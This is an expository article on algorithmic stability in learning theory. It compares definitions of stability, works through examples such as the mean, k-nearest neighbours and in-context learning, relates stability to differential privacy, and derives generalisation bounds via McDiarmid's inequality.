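# Algorithmic stability: the learning algorithm as a function of its training set, and what this implies for hyper-parameter choice

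## A learning algorithm as a function of its training set

A learning algorithm is stable if changing one of its training examples changes the result only a little. This matters because a model that does well on its training examples may do badly on new ones, which are usually what people care about. If the algorithm is stable, in a sense that later sections make exact, the difference between the model's performance on training examples and on new ones is provably small. Many of the settings people adjust when they train a model, such as the number of training steps, also affect how stable the training is, so the theory is relevant to choosing them.

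To state any of this exactly, we have to treat the whole training procedure as a mathematical function that takes a dataset and returns a predictor.

### Basic terms

An example z = (x, y) pairs an input x with a label y, such as a house's floor area and its price. A predictor f assigns a label to every input. The loss ℓ(f, z) measures how badly f does on z; for numerical labels, a common choice is the squared error, (y − f(x))². A training set S holds n examples. The theory assumes that they are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and that new examples will come from the same distribution.

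The risk of a predictor, R(f), is its expected loss on a new example. We can't compute it because we don't know the distribution that examples come from, but we can compute the empirical risk, R_S(f), which is the average loss on the n training examples. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. It tends to be positive because the learning algorithm chose f to fit the training examples. A predictor with a small gap can still be bad. For example, a predictor that is wrong half the time on both training and new examples has a gap of zero.

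*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a learning algorithm as a function A that maps a dataset S of size n to a predictor A(S). A hyper-parameter, such as the regularisation strength or the learning rate, is a setting that determines which function A is used. The weights of a trained network are not hyper-parameters, because they are part of the function's output.

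Their definition assumes that the algorithm is deterministic, only to keep the notation simple, and symmetric, meaning that the order of the examples in S makes no difference. The leave-one-out error averages the loss on each training example of the predictor trained on the other n − 1 examples, so A must also accept training sets of that size. Cornec (2018), in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors*, accordingly defines a learning algorithm on datasets of every size.

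Much of modern training is random. In *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005) account for this by giving the algorithm a second input r, so that the predictor is A(S, r). The input r stands for everything random in the procedure, such as the initial weights of a neural network, and they assume that it is independent of the data. Once r is fixed, A is again a deterministic function of S, but it may no longer be symmetric. If r selects the examples in positions 3, 17 and 40, swapping the third example with the fourth changes what the algorithm learns from. Because of this loss of symmetry, their bound on the mean-square error of the leave-one-out estimate has constants four times as large as Bousquet and Elisseeff's. Kearns and Ron (1997) pointed out in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation* that if the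 examples are shuffled at random before training, the probability of each possible predictor no longer depends on the order in which the data arrived.

### A predictor that is a single number

Suppose every label lies between 0 and 1, there are no inputs, and the predictor is one constant c that serves as the guess for every future label. The algorithm picks the c that minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − c)² + λc²,

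the average squared error plus a penalty on large values of c. The regularisation strength λ is the hyper-parameter. Setting the derivative to zero gives −2(ȳ − c) + 2λc = 0, where ȳ is the mean of the labels, and so c = ȳ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0 the algorithm returns the mean, and a larger λ shrinks the mean towards zero.

Replacing one label with any other moves the mean by at most 1/n, so c moves by at most 1/(n(1 + λ)). With 100 labels, that is 0.01 when λ = 0 and 0.005 when λ = 1. The squared error on any new label changes by at most twice as much, 0.02 when λ = 0 and 0.01 when λ = 1. The expected generalisation gap is 2σ²/(n(1 + λ)), where σ² is the variance of the labels, so it also halves when λ goes from 0 to 1. Labels between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so with 100 labels the expected gap is at most 0.005 when λ = 0 and 0.0025 when λ = 1.

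This extra stability can reduce accuracy. If every label equals 1, the algorithm with λ = 0 predicts 1 and has no error, while with λ = 1 it predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25 on both training and new labels. The same trade-off occurs in ridge regression, which fits a linear predictor with a penalty on the squared size of its coefficients. When the input variables are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, ridge regression divides each ordinary least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ (Breiman, 1996, *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*).

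Other ways of turning 100 labels into one number can be much more sensitive to a single label than the mean is. If the algorithm returns the maximum, and 99 labels are 0 and one is 1, replacing the 1 with a 0 moves the prediction from 1 to 0. The median can jump as far. Suppose it is defined as the 50th smallest label, and 50 labels are 0 and 50 are 1. The median is then 0, and changing a single 0 to a 1 makes it 1. (If the median is instead the average of the two middle values, replacing one label out of 100 moves it by at most 0.5, but a jump of 1 is still possible with an odd number of labels.) More data does not help with either rule, since the same examples work with a million labels, whereas the mean's sensitivity falls as 1/n. These are worst cases, however. When the labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, replacing one usually moves the median very little, so it matters whether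 a definition of stability refers to the worst dataset or a typical one.

### One predictor's gap and the worst gap in a class

When an algorithm returns a predictor with an empirical risk of 0.05, its user wants to know how far the true risk may be from 0.05. Bousquet and Elisseeff set out to bound this gap for A(S), the predictor that the particular algorithm returns from training set S. Learning theory had more often used uniform convergence, which bounds the worst gap over all predictors in some class F from which the algorithm might have chosen. If the worst gap is small, so is the gap for the predictor the algorithm chose.

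Its classic result, due to Vladimir Vapnik, concerns yes-or-no classification. It measures the richness of F by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that predictors in F can label in every possible way. In the form that Kearns and Ron give, with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor in F has a gap smaller than

2 √( (d (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(9/δ)) / n ).

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.19. The formula does not depend on the algorithm, which is convenient because the bound then holds for any search through F, however erratic.

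The same generality makes it useless when F is too rich. A procedure that returns the same predictor for every training set has a gap of order 1/√n, which is ordinary sampling error. But if F contains all functions, and inputs rarely repeat, some member of F has the right label for every example in S and the wrong one almost everywhere else, so the worst gap over F is close to 1. A less artificial example is nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example, or the majority label among the k closest. The predictors it can produce have infinite VC dimension.

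How much this limits uniform convergence depends on the problem. In standard supervised classification, a problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds, so uniform convergence is enough to determine whether learning is possible. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012), a thesis on a broader class of learning problems, describes some that are learnable without uniform convergence and identifies stability as the mechanism. For neural networks, the obvious remedy is to shrink F to the predictors that training actually reaches. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed cases where this also fails. They proved that even over only the classifiers that gradient descent outputs and whose test error is below some small ε, uniform convergence cannot give a bound on the gap better than 1 − ε. This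 is a strong result against uniform convergence in those cases, but it does not establish that stability does better for deep networks.

### Early work

Stability theory grew out of the study of nearest-neighbour rules, for which a theory based on the size of a class was of little use. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied rules whose decision depends only on the k training examples closest to the input. They proved that the mean-square difference between the risk and the leave-one-out error is at most a constant divided by n, whatever the distribution. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution free inequalities for the deleted and holdout error estimates*, quote the bound as (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n². With k = 1 and 10,000 examples, the leave-one-out error is then typically within about 0.025 of the risk.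 The empirical risk could not have such a guarantee, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so with k = 1 the empirical risk is zero however bad the predictor is.

A companion paper, *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds for Potential Function Rules* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979), made the role of stability explicit. It showed that for any symmetric rule, the same mean-square difference is at most 1/(2n) plus three times the probability that deleting one training example changes the decision on a new input. This bound depends only on n and how often a deletion changes the decision, regardless of the class of predictors.

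Leo Breiman came to the subject from statistical practice and argued by example and simulation, without a formal definition. He called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the predictors it produces. He counted decision trees, neural networks and subset selection (linear regression on a few chosen variables) as unstable, and ridge regression and nearest neighbours as stable. He found that the prediction error of an unstable procedure is a noisy function of its hyper-parameter setting, so choosing the setting by estimated error loses more accuracy than it would with a stable procedure.

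In a 1999 journal paper, Kearns and Ron doubted that many useful algorithms keep their predictor nearly fixed when the data change. An algorithm that minimises empirical risk may settle near a mediocre predictor on a small sample, then move to a distant, better one as examples accumulate. They therefore required only that the predictor's risk stay nearly fixed. In 2002, Bousquet and Elisseeff instead imposed a much stricter condition, uniform stability, and obtained much sharper guarantees from it. They showed that ridge regression and support vector machines satisfy this condition.

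### What belongs inside the function

In practice, training involves many steps besides the named algorithm, and a stability guarantee for A covers only the steps that A includes. As a rule of thumb, a choice is part of the function if a different training set could have changed it, and a hyper-parameter if someone fixed it without looking at the data.

A random seed is neither, as long as nobody selects it by its results. It determines r, and it still affects the outcome. Kearns and Ron observe that gradient descent from random starting points can end in different places on the same data. Breiman's *Arcing classifiers* counts a method as unstable if small changes to its training set or its construction have large effects. If someone tries ten seeds and keeps the one with the lowest error on held-out data, r is no longer independent of the data.

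Early stopping ends training before the empirical risk reaches its minimum, and the stopping time can be either a fixed hyper-parameter or a function of the data. If a configuration file sets training to stop after T = 10,000 steps, T is a hyper-parameter. If training instead stops when the loss on m validation examples begins to rise, the training time depends on those examples, so they are part of the algorithm's input. An example's effect then depends on whether it is in the training part or the validation part. Choosing λ or the learning rate on validation data likewise makes the selection part of the algorithm and the validation data part of its input.

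Preprocessing can also depend on the training set S, which is easier to miss. Dividing pixel values by 255, the top of their range, is a fixed step, but dividing by the largest value in the training set is a computation on S. One example can change that maximum a lot, so the whole procedure may not be stable even if the algorithm that runs after this step is. The usual name of a method does not identify the function either. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) ran CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, on datasets from an earlier comparison of classifiers and got different error rates for some of them. He listed three possible reasons: differences in how the trees were pruned, the minimum number of examples in a node (which the earlier project had not specified), and the preprocessing of one dataset.

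An analyst who plots the data, drops two odd points and then chooses a linear model is also computing something from S, so in principle the analyst is part of A. Stability concerns what would have happened with other data. In practice, nobody can test this by rerunning the analysis on a neighbouring dataset unless the analyst writes the rule down first, since the analyst has already seen S and may not follow any fixed rule.

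The least familiar case is a language model with frozen weights. Such a model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, fit it into the same definition. Put the examples S and a new input x into the prompt, and let f_S(x) be the model's output. For fixed weights, this maps each set of examples to a predictor, so the frozen model is itself a learning algorithm. (The pretraining that produced the weights is a different one, with a far larger training set.) For a simplified transformer with D layers they proved that replacing one of n prompt examples changes the output by at most

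2 ((1 + Γ)e^Γ)^D / (2n + 1),

where Γ limits how strongly one token can attend to another. The dependence on n is the same 1/n as for the mean. The constant is another matter. With 12 layers and Γ = 0.1 it is about 10, and 100 examples give a bound of about 0.1. With Γ = 1 it is about 670 million, and the bound is empty for any prompt that anyone would write. Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound: models with the GPT-2 architecture became less sensitive to a changed example as prompts grew longer.

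Symmetry, the assumption that the order of the training examples doesn't matter, is the assumption most likely to fail here, because a prompt is a sequence. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took ten sets of examples for each task, put each set into ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 0.0197 when a fixed set was reordered. It was only slightly higher, 0.0225, when a different set was used, even though that replaces every example and not just one. The study tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters and the small GPT-5-nano, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

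Other measurements suggest that sensitivity to example order depends mainly on the kind of task. In the text-classification and linear-regression prompts of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), reordering the examples produced a standard deviation of about 11% of the mean loss, which the paper treats as minor. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that, for 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, sensitivity to order falls as the number of examples grows on tasks without reasoning, but rises on tasks where the examples contain worked reasoning. A model trained specifically for in-context prediction can come close to symmetry even though its architecture does not enforce it. In a logistic-regression test in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), predictions under different orders were almost identical. Symmetry can also be built in, and *Universal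 Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) does this with an in-context learner whose output provably does not depend on the order of its examples. For an ordinary language model, Kearns and Ron's shuffle still makes the distribution of outputs independent of the original order, though any single answer may depend on the shuffled order.

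## Definitions of stability and how they differ

Definitions of stability differ in whether a training example is removed or replaced, in which quantity they compare before and after, and in whether that quantity must change little in every case or only on average. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues warn that many published notions are incomparable and that slight changes in a definition can radically alter its behaviour.

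S∖i is the training set S without its i-th example zᵢ, and Sⁱ is S with zᵢ replaced by another example zᵢ′. S and Sⁱ are neighbouring datasets, meaning they have the same size and differ in one example. The letter z stands for a test point, and E for an average over independent draws of all the examples involved.

### Uniform stability and the factor of 2

An algorithm A has uniform stability β if

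|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)| ≤ β

for every training set S, every position i, every replacement zᵢ′ and every test point z. This is a worst case in every respect. The distribution of the data does not appear, so a value of β proved for an algorithm holds whatever data it meets. The mean of 100 labels between 0 and 1, scored by squared error, has β = 0.02.

Bousquet and Elisseeff stated the condition for removal, with S∖i in place of Sⁱ. Removal stability β implies replacement stability 2β, because deleting the i-th example from S and from Sⁱ leaves the same set. By the triangle inequality,

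|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)| ≤ |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| + |ℓ(A(S∖i), z) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z)| ≤ 2β.

The factor of 2 between the deletion and replacement bounds is only an upper limit. If the algorithm predicts the mean of n labels between 0 and 1, deleting or replacing one label changes the prediction by at most 1/n in both cases.

Replacement stability does not imply removal stability. If an algorithm predicts 0 when the training set size n is even and 1 when n is odd, replacing an example never changes its prediction, but deleting one always does. Removal stability can also fail to imply replacement stability if the removal condition covers only the loss at the deleted example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use removal conditions of this kind and call removal and replacement stability incomparable in general.

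### Weaker definitions

Hypothesis stability replaces the worst case with an average over training sets and new test points. For every i,

E |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β.

A dataset on which the algorithm behaves erratically now counts only in proportion to its probability. But β then depends on the distribution, which the user doesn't know, unless someone proves a value that holds for all distributions.

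Pointwise hypothesis stability has the same form, but the test point is the deleted example:

E |ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S∖i), zᵢ)| ≤ β.

It compares the loss on an example when the algorithm has trained on it with the loss when it has not.

Error stability compares risks. For every S and every i,

|R(A(S)) − R(A(S∖i))| ≤ β.

The risk is an average over test points, so the predictor may change on many inputs as long as the resulting increases and decreases in loss cancel. This definition still requires the limit on the change in risk to hold for every training set. Kearns and Ron, who introduced the notion, let the limit fail with some small probability over the draw of S.

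In average replace-one stability, from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, everything is an average, and the absolute value comes last:

|(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ′)]| ≤ β.

In the first term zᵢ′ is a new example, and in the second it is a training example, so the left-hand side equals the size of the expected generalisation gap. They also define a version that takes the worst case over S and z but averages over the position i. Suppose an algorithm trains on only the first 100 of 10,000 examples. Replacing one of those 100 might change the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one) from 0 to 1, so the uniform stability can be 1. Replacing any of the other 9,900 has no effect, so the average over positions is at most 0.01.

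Argument stability leaves the loss out and measures the predictor itself, or its parameters. For every pair of neighbouring datasets,

‖A(S) − A(Sⁱ)‖ ≤ α.

If moving the parameters by a distance r changes the loss at any test point by at most Lr, the loss is L-Lipschitz in the parameters, and argument stability α gives uniform stability β = Lα. *Algorithmic stability and hypothesis complexity* (Liu, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) uses linear predictors and a loss that is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, so the constant also includes the largest possible input norm B, and β = LBα. Uniform stability does not imply argument stability, because if a feature is zero in every possible input, a linear predictor's weight on it can change by any amount without affecting the loss.

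Papers sometimes use the same name for different definitions of stability, so it is safer to compare formulas than names. Liu and colleagues call argument stability "uniform hypothesis stability", but Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, use that phrase for Bousquet and Elisseeff's uniform stability.

### Which definition implies which

Uniform stability β under removal implies hypothesis, pointwise hypothesis and error stability with the same β, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. Hypothesis stability implies an averaged form of error stability, E |R(A(S)) − R(A(S∖i))| ≤ β. Bousquet and Elisseeff state that it implies error stability itself, but this does not follow from their definitions, because error stability must hold for every training set and hypothesis stability bounds only an average over training sets.

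If both notions use replacement, pointwise hypothesis stability β implies hypothesis stability 2β. Putting a new test point z into position i of either S or its neighbour Sⁱ produces the same dataset, S*. The pointwise condition limits the average change in the loss at z to β between S and S*, and also between Sⁱ and S*, so the average change between S and Sⁱ is at most 2β. Kutin and Niyogi prove a version of this in which the limits hold with high probability. Pointwise stability under replacement also implies average replace-one stability with the same β, because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values.

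Most of the other implications between the definitions are false, and a few simple algorithms provide counterexamples. The values below are for the 0-1 loss and 100 training examples. The first four columns are for removing a training example, and the last is for replacing one.

| Algorithm | Hypothesis | Pointwise | Error | Uniform | Average replace-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
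| Memoriser | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Majority label | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.8 | 1 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| Rotating half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An algorithm that predicts 1 whatever its training data is perfectly stable under every definition. But it is useless if most labels are 0, because its risk and empirical risk are both high.

The memoriser, a special case of an example from Kutin and Niyogi, returns the stored label for any input in its training set and 1 for every other input. Suppose inputs never repeat and 30% of labels are 0. Deleting an example can change the prediction only at that example's input, and a new example has probability 0 of having the same input, so hypothesis and error stability are both 0. Yet the empirical risk is 0 and the risk is 0.3. A definition of stability reflects this gap only if it includes the change in loss at the example that was deleted or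 replaced. Pointwise and average replace-one stability include it, as does uniform stability, because it covers every test point.

The majority rule predicts whichever label is more common in S, and 0 in a tie. If 90% of labels are 1 and S has 100 examples, deleting one can change the prediction only when S has exactly 50 of each label, which practically never happens. In that case, though, deleting a 0 lowers the risk from 0.9 to 0.1. So hypothesis stability can be almost perfect while error stability, which is a worst case over datasets, is very poor.

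The rotating-half example comes from Kearns and Ron. Inputs are positions on a circle, the true label is always 0, and every available predictor assigns the label 1 to exactly half of the circle, so the risk is always 1/2. The algorithm adds up the positions in its training set to decide where that half begins. Deleting an example therefore rotates the half by an arbitrary amount and changes half of all predictions on average. Error stability is still 0 because the risk does not change. Average replace-one stability is also 0, because the loss rises as often as it falls.

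Kutin and Niyogi also considered a compromise in which the change must be small at the worst test point, except for a small fraction of datasets and replacements. This definition admits the majority rule when one label is clearly more common, but it is still too strict for some well-behaved algorithms. Suppose that inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that labels are negative below some unknown threshold and positive above it. An algorithm puts its own threshold between the largest negative and the smallest positive training input, at a point that depends on the average of all the training inputs. Nearly any replacement then shifts the threshold slightly, and any input between the old and new positions gets a different label. The worst-case change is therefore 1 for almost every dataset, even though a randomly drawn input would hardly ever fall between the two positions.

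### Classifiers and the 0-1 loss

Three rows of the uniform column have the value 1 because the 0-1 loss takes only two values, so uniform stability can only be 0 or 1. If it is 0, no replacement changes any prediction. Since n replacements can turn any training set into any other, the algorithm must then return the same classifier for all of them. Any algorithm whose classifier depends on the training set therefore has uniform stability 1, so this measure can't distinguish a good classification algorithm from an erratic one when the output is only a label.

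Bousquet and Elisseeff's way out is to use the number behind the label. Many classifiers compute a real-valued output f(x) and predict its sign, with labels y of −1 and 1. The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and its size reflects the classifier's confidence. For a chosen margin γ > 0, the margin loss is

- 1 if y·f(x) ≤ 0,
- 1 − y·f(x)/γ if y·f(x) is between 0 and γ,
- 0 if y·f(x) ≥ γ.

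The margin loss has slope at most 1/γ, so if deleting a training example changes the output at every input by at most β, the margin loss changes by at most β/γ. If the output for a positive example falls from 0.005 to −0.005, the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1, but with γ = 0.5 the margin loss rises only from 0.99 to 1.

The margin loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so an upper bound on it also bounds the misclassification rate. It also penalizes correct answers given with little confidence. A larger γ improves the stability but increases this penalty. γ is used only in the analysis and does not change the trained classifier, so it is not a hyper-parameter of A. Its value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the outputs, since multiplying every output by 10 also multiplies β by 10.

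Randomisation is another way around this problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let an algorithm return a distribution over predictors and score it by its expected loss, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose an algorithm predicts 1 everywhere with probability equal to the share of 1s in the training set, and otherwise predicts 0 everywhere. Replacing one of the n training examples changes the expected loss by at most 1/n. But the algorithm is less accurate than one that always predicts the majority label. If 90% of labels are 1, its expected risk is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for always predicting 1.

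### Nearest neighbours and a misleading lesson about k

The first hyper-parameter that stability theory seemed to help choose was k, the number of neighbours that vote in the k-nearest-neighbour rule, but the guidance was poor.

A full definition has to specify how to break ties. *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation for estimating the risk of the k-Nearest Neighbor* (Celisse and Mary-Huard, 2015) breaks distance ties by choosing the example with the lower index, and vote ties by flipping a coin. Choosing the lower index makes the order of the data matter. Devroye and Wagner avoid this by assigning each example a random number and using it to break distance ties.

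Deleting an example can change the prediction at a new input only if the example is one of its k neighbours. Each of the n examples is equally likely to be among them, so the probability of a change is at most k/n. For two labels, Devroye and Wagner improved on this by noticing that the vote must also be close. They bounded the probability of a close vote by 4/√(2πk), and showed that they could multiply the two:

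(k/n) · 4/√(2πk) = (4/n)√(k/2π).

This is an upper bound on the hypothesis stability of the rule under the 0-1 loss, for any distribution. The bound is smaller than k/n when k is at least 3. With 10,000 examples and k = 100, it is about 0.0016, while k/n is 0.01. Uniform stability under the 0-1 loss is 1, because there is always some training set in which one example can change the outcome of a vote.

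The bound grows with k, so choosing k to minimise it gives k = 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff call this "somehow counter-intuitive", since a vote among many neighbours seems more robust to noise.

A small calculation supports the intuition. Suppose the correct label is always 1, but each recorded label, in both training and test data, is wrong with probability 0.2, so no rule can have a risk below 0.2. For odd k, deleting a training example changes a k-nearest-neighbour prediction only if the example is one of the k neighbours, the other k − 1 are evenly split, and the next-nearest example, which replaces it, has a different label. Multiplying the probabilities of these three conditions gives the exact hypothesis stability.

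| k | Bound on hypothesis stability | Exact value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6/n | 0.32/n | 0.32 |
| 5 | 3.6/n | 0.25/n | 0.235 |
| 25 | 8.0/n | 0.006/n | 0.200 |

As k rises from 1 to 25, the bound becomes five times larger, while the rule becomes about fifty times more stable and also more accurate. The bound has to hold for every distribution, including one where labels are fair coin flips and close votes are common. In that case the hypothesis stability coefficient does grow with k, roughly as √(k/2π)/n, which is a quarter of the bound. But every choice of k then has the same risk, 1/2.

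So a looser bound does not necessarily mean a worse algorithm. The bound limits instability under the least favourable distribution, and the algorithm with the looser bound may be the more stable one. Even knowing the exact stability would not be enough to choose k, because stability governs how well an error estimate tracks the risk, not how high the risk is. In the example, a larger k can't hurt because the correct label is the same everywhere, but in most problems it eventually brings in distant neighbours with different correct labels, and stability does not measure the resulting error.

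By contrast, other stability results for the same rule give smaller bounds as k grows. If the rule outputs the share of neighbours voting for label 1, one replacement changes that share by at most 1/k, so its uniform stability under the absolute loss |y − f(x)| is 1/k. (This is trivial only for k = 1, although Bousquet and Elisseeff describe uniform stability as trivial in this case too.) Devroye and Wagner also bounded the mean-square difference between the risk and the empirical risk. Their bound contains the term 8/√(2πk) and is very loose, since this term is 0.64 with k = 25 and the mean-square difference can never exceed 1.

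Bousquet and Elisseeff mention sharper, exponential bounds on the leave-one-out error and say that these do not depend on k, but Devroye and Wagner's exponential bound for general k-local rules does depend on k. In two dimensions, Devroye and Wagner's bound requires about 4 million examples to guarantee with 95% probability that the leave-one-out error is within 0.1 of the risk when k = 1, and about 100 million when k = 25. This does not show that the rule with k = 25 needs 25 times as much data, because the factor of k comes from a worst-case count of how many points can share a neighbour.

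### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a much stronger condition, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006 to protect the people whose records make up a dataset. It applies to randomised algorithms. An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ E).

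The probabilities are over the algorithm's own randomness, and the datasets are arbitrary. When ε is small, someone who sees the output learns very little about whether a particular record was in the data. This definition limits how much the probability of any event can change, while uniform stability limits only the change in expected loss at a test point.

Stability follows when the loss lies between 0 and M. The expectation of such a quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds t, for t from 0 to M. "The loss at z exceeds t" is a statement about the output, so the privacy condition applies to it at every t:

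E ℓ(A(S), z) = ∫₀ᴹ P(ℓ(A(S), z) > t) dt ≤ e^ε ∫₀ᴹ P(ℓ(A(S′), z) > t) dt = e^ε · E ℓ(A(S′), z).

So the expected loss under S exceeds that under S′ by at most (1 − e^(−ε)) E ℓ(A(S), z), which is at most M(1 − e^(−ε)). Exchanging S and S′ gives the same bound in the other direction. An ε-differentially private algorithm therefore has uniform stability of at most M(1 − e^(−ε)) in expected loss, which is at most Mε. A common relaxation adds a small constant τ (most authors write δ) to the right-hand side of the privacy condition, which adds at most Mτ to the stability.

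The stability is about 0.01M when ε = 0.01, but 0.63M when ε = 1, which is of little use. This argument gives stability of order 1/n only if ε is also of order 1/n.

Even a very stable algorithm may not be differentially private. The mean of n labels between 0 and 1 is stable, but it is deterministic, so the output can equal 0.37 with probability 1 under S and probability 0 under S′, which no finite ε allows. Adding Laplace noise with scale 1/(nε) makes the mean ε-differentially private. For 100 labels and ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.1 and the noise adds 0.02 to the expected squared error.

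## Why a stable algorithm generalises

If changing one training example hardly changes the predictor, then the predictor's loss on a training example is close to what it would have been if that example had been left out of training. That second loss is a loss on unseen data, and the risk is an average of such losses. The risk and the empirical risk must therefore be close, at least on average over training sets.

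### The expected gap is at most β

Let A be a learning algorithm with uniform stability β under replacement, and let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be its training set. For each position i, let zᵢ′ be one more example, so that z₁, …, zₙ and zᵢ′ are independent draws from the same distribution.

The new example zᵢ′ is independent of the training set S, so the average loss on it is the expected risk: E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′) = E R(A(S)).

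Next, swap zᵢ and zᵢ′. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so the swap leaves all probabilities unchanged, and

E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) = E ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ′).

On each side, the algorithm has trained on the example that serves as the test point. Averaging the left-hand side over i gives the expected empirical risk. Subtracting it from the expected risk gives

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), zᵢ′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), zᵢ′)].

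S and Sⁱ are neighbouring datasets, so each difference on the right is at most β, and so is their average. Averaging over i also makes the symmetry assumption unnecessary.

The bound can be loose because β combines the worst replacement with the worst test point, and the two rarely occur together. For the mean of 100 labels between 0 and 1, β is 0.02, but the expected gap is at most 0.005.

The proof requires the examples to be independent. Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs contains only 2,500 different ones, each four times. Swapping out one copy leaves three in the training set, so the photograph is still not new to the algorithm. Making it new requires swapping all four, which raises the bound to 4β. If the new data come from a different distribution, stability does not bound the risk on them.

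### McDiarmid's inequality and the 2002 bound

An average generalisation gap near zero doesn't guarantee a small gap on the one training set a user has, because large positive and negative gaps could cancel in the average. Markov's inequality is the usual way to show that a large value is unlikely when the average is small, but it applies only to quantities that are never negative. The gap can be negative, as Feldman and Vondrák (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

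Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore turned to an inequality that Colin McDiarmid published in 1989. It concerns any function F of n independent inputs. If changing the i-th input alone never changes F by more than cᵢ, then for every t > 0

P(F − E F ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ cᵢ²).

To see why, we can reveal the inputs one at a time and update the expected value of F after each. This estimate starts at E F and ends at F. Whatever the earlier inputs were, the i-th update averages zero and, because the inputs are independent, lies in an interval of width cᵢ. The updates partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so n updates of size c typically add up to about c√n rather than cn.

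The exponential form comes from Hoeffding's lemma. If X has mean zero and lies in an interval of width c, then E exp(sX) ≤ exp(s²c²/8) for every s. Combining the n updates bounds the probability of a deviation of at least t by exp(s²V/8 − st) for any s > 0, where V = Σ cᵢ². Setting s = 4t/V minimises this bound and gives the inequality.

Now let F be the generalisation gap. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most β. In the empirical risk, the other n − 1 losses change by at most β each, and the loss at the replaced position changes by at most M, the bound on the loss. The gap therefore changes by at most 2β + M/n. With this value for every cᵢ, and β as the limit on the expected gap, McDiarmid's inequality shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

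R(A(S)) ≤ R_S(A(S)) + β + (2nβ + M) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This is Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 bound, restated for replacing a training example. Their version, for removing one, has 2β in place of β throughout. For a randomised algorithm, the same argument applies to the loss averaged over the algorithm's randomness and bounds the averaged gap.

The bound works well when β is of order 1/n. The mean has β = 2/n, so with 10,000 labels and δ = 0.01 the gap is at most 0.08. With β = 0.01, which is 1/√n here, the bound is 3.1, which is uninformative because a loss between 0 and 1 cannot produce a gap above 1. This matters because regularised learners often have β near 1/√n when their settings are chosen for accuracy.

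This proof doesn't work for the weaker definitions of stability, because the limits cᵢ must hold for every dataset. From pointwise hypothesis stability β under removal, Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained a bound of √((M² + 12Mnβ)/(2nδ)). Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes that bound ten times larger, but it multiplies the deviation in McDiarmid's inequality by only √2. A very small δ is useful when comparing training runs with many settings, because the guarantee must hold for all the runs at once. In *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, Feldman and Vondrák (2019) give this as a reason for wanting high-probability bounds.

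### Where the 2002 proof loses a factor of √n

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, trace the loss of sharpness to correlations that the 2002 proof ignores. For each example zᵢ, they define a term gᵢ by training the algorithm with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example, subtracting the resulting predictor's loss at zᵢ from its risk, and averaging over the fresh example. By stability, the average of the n terms is within 2β of the generalisation gap.

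The predictor in each term gᵢ was not trained on zᵢ, so gᵢ has mean zero over the draw of zᵢ, whatever the other examples are. Changing a different example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2β.

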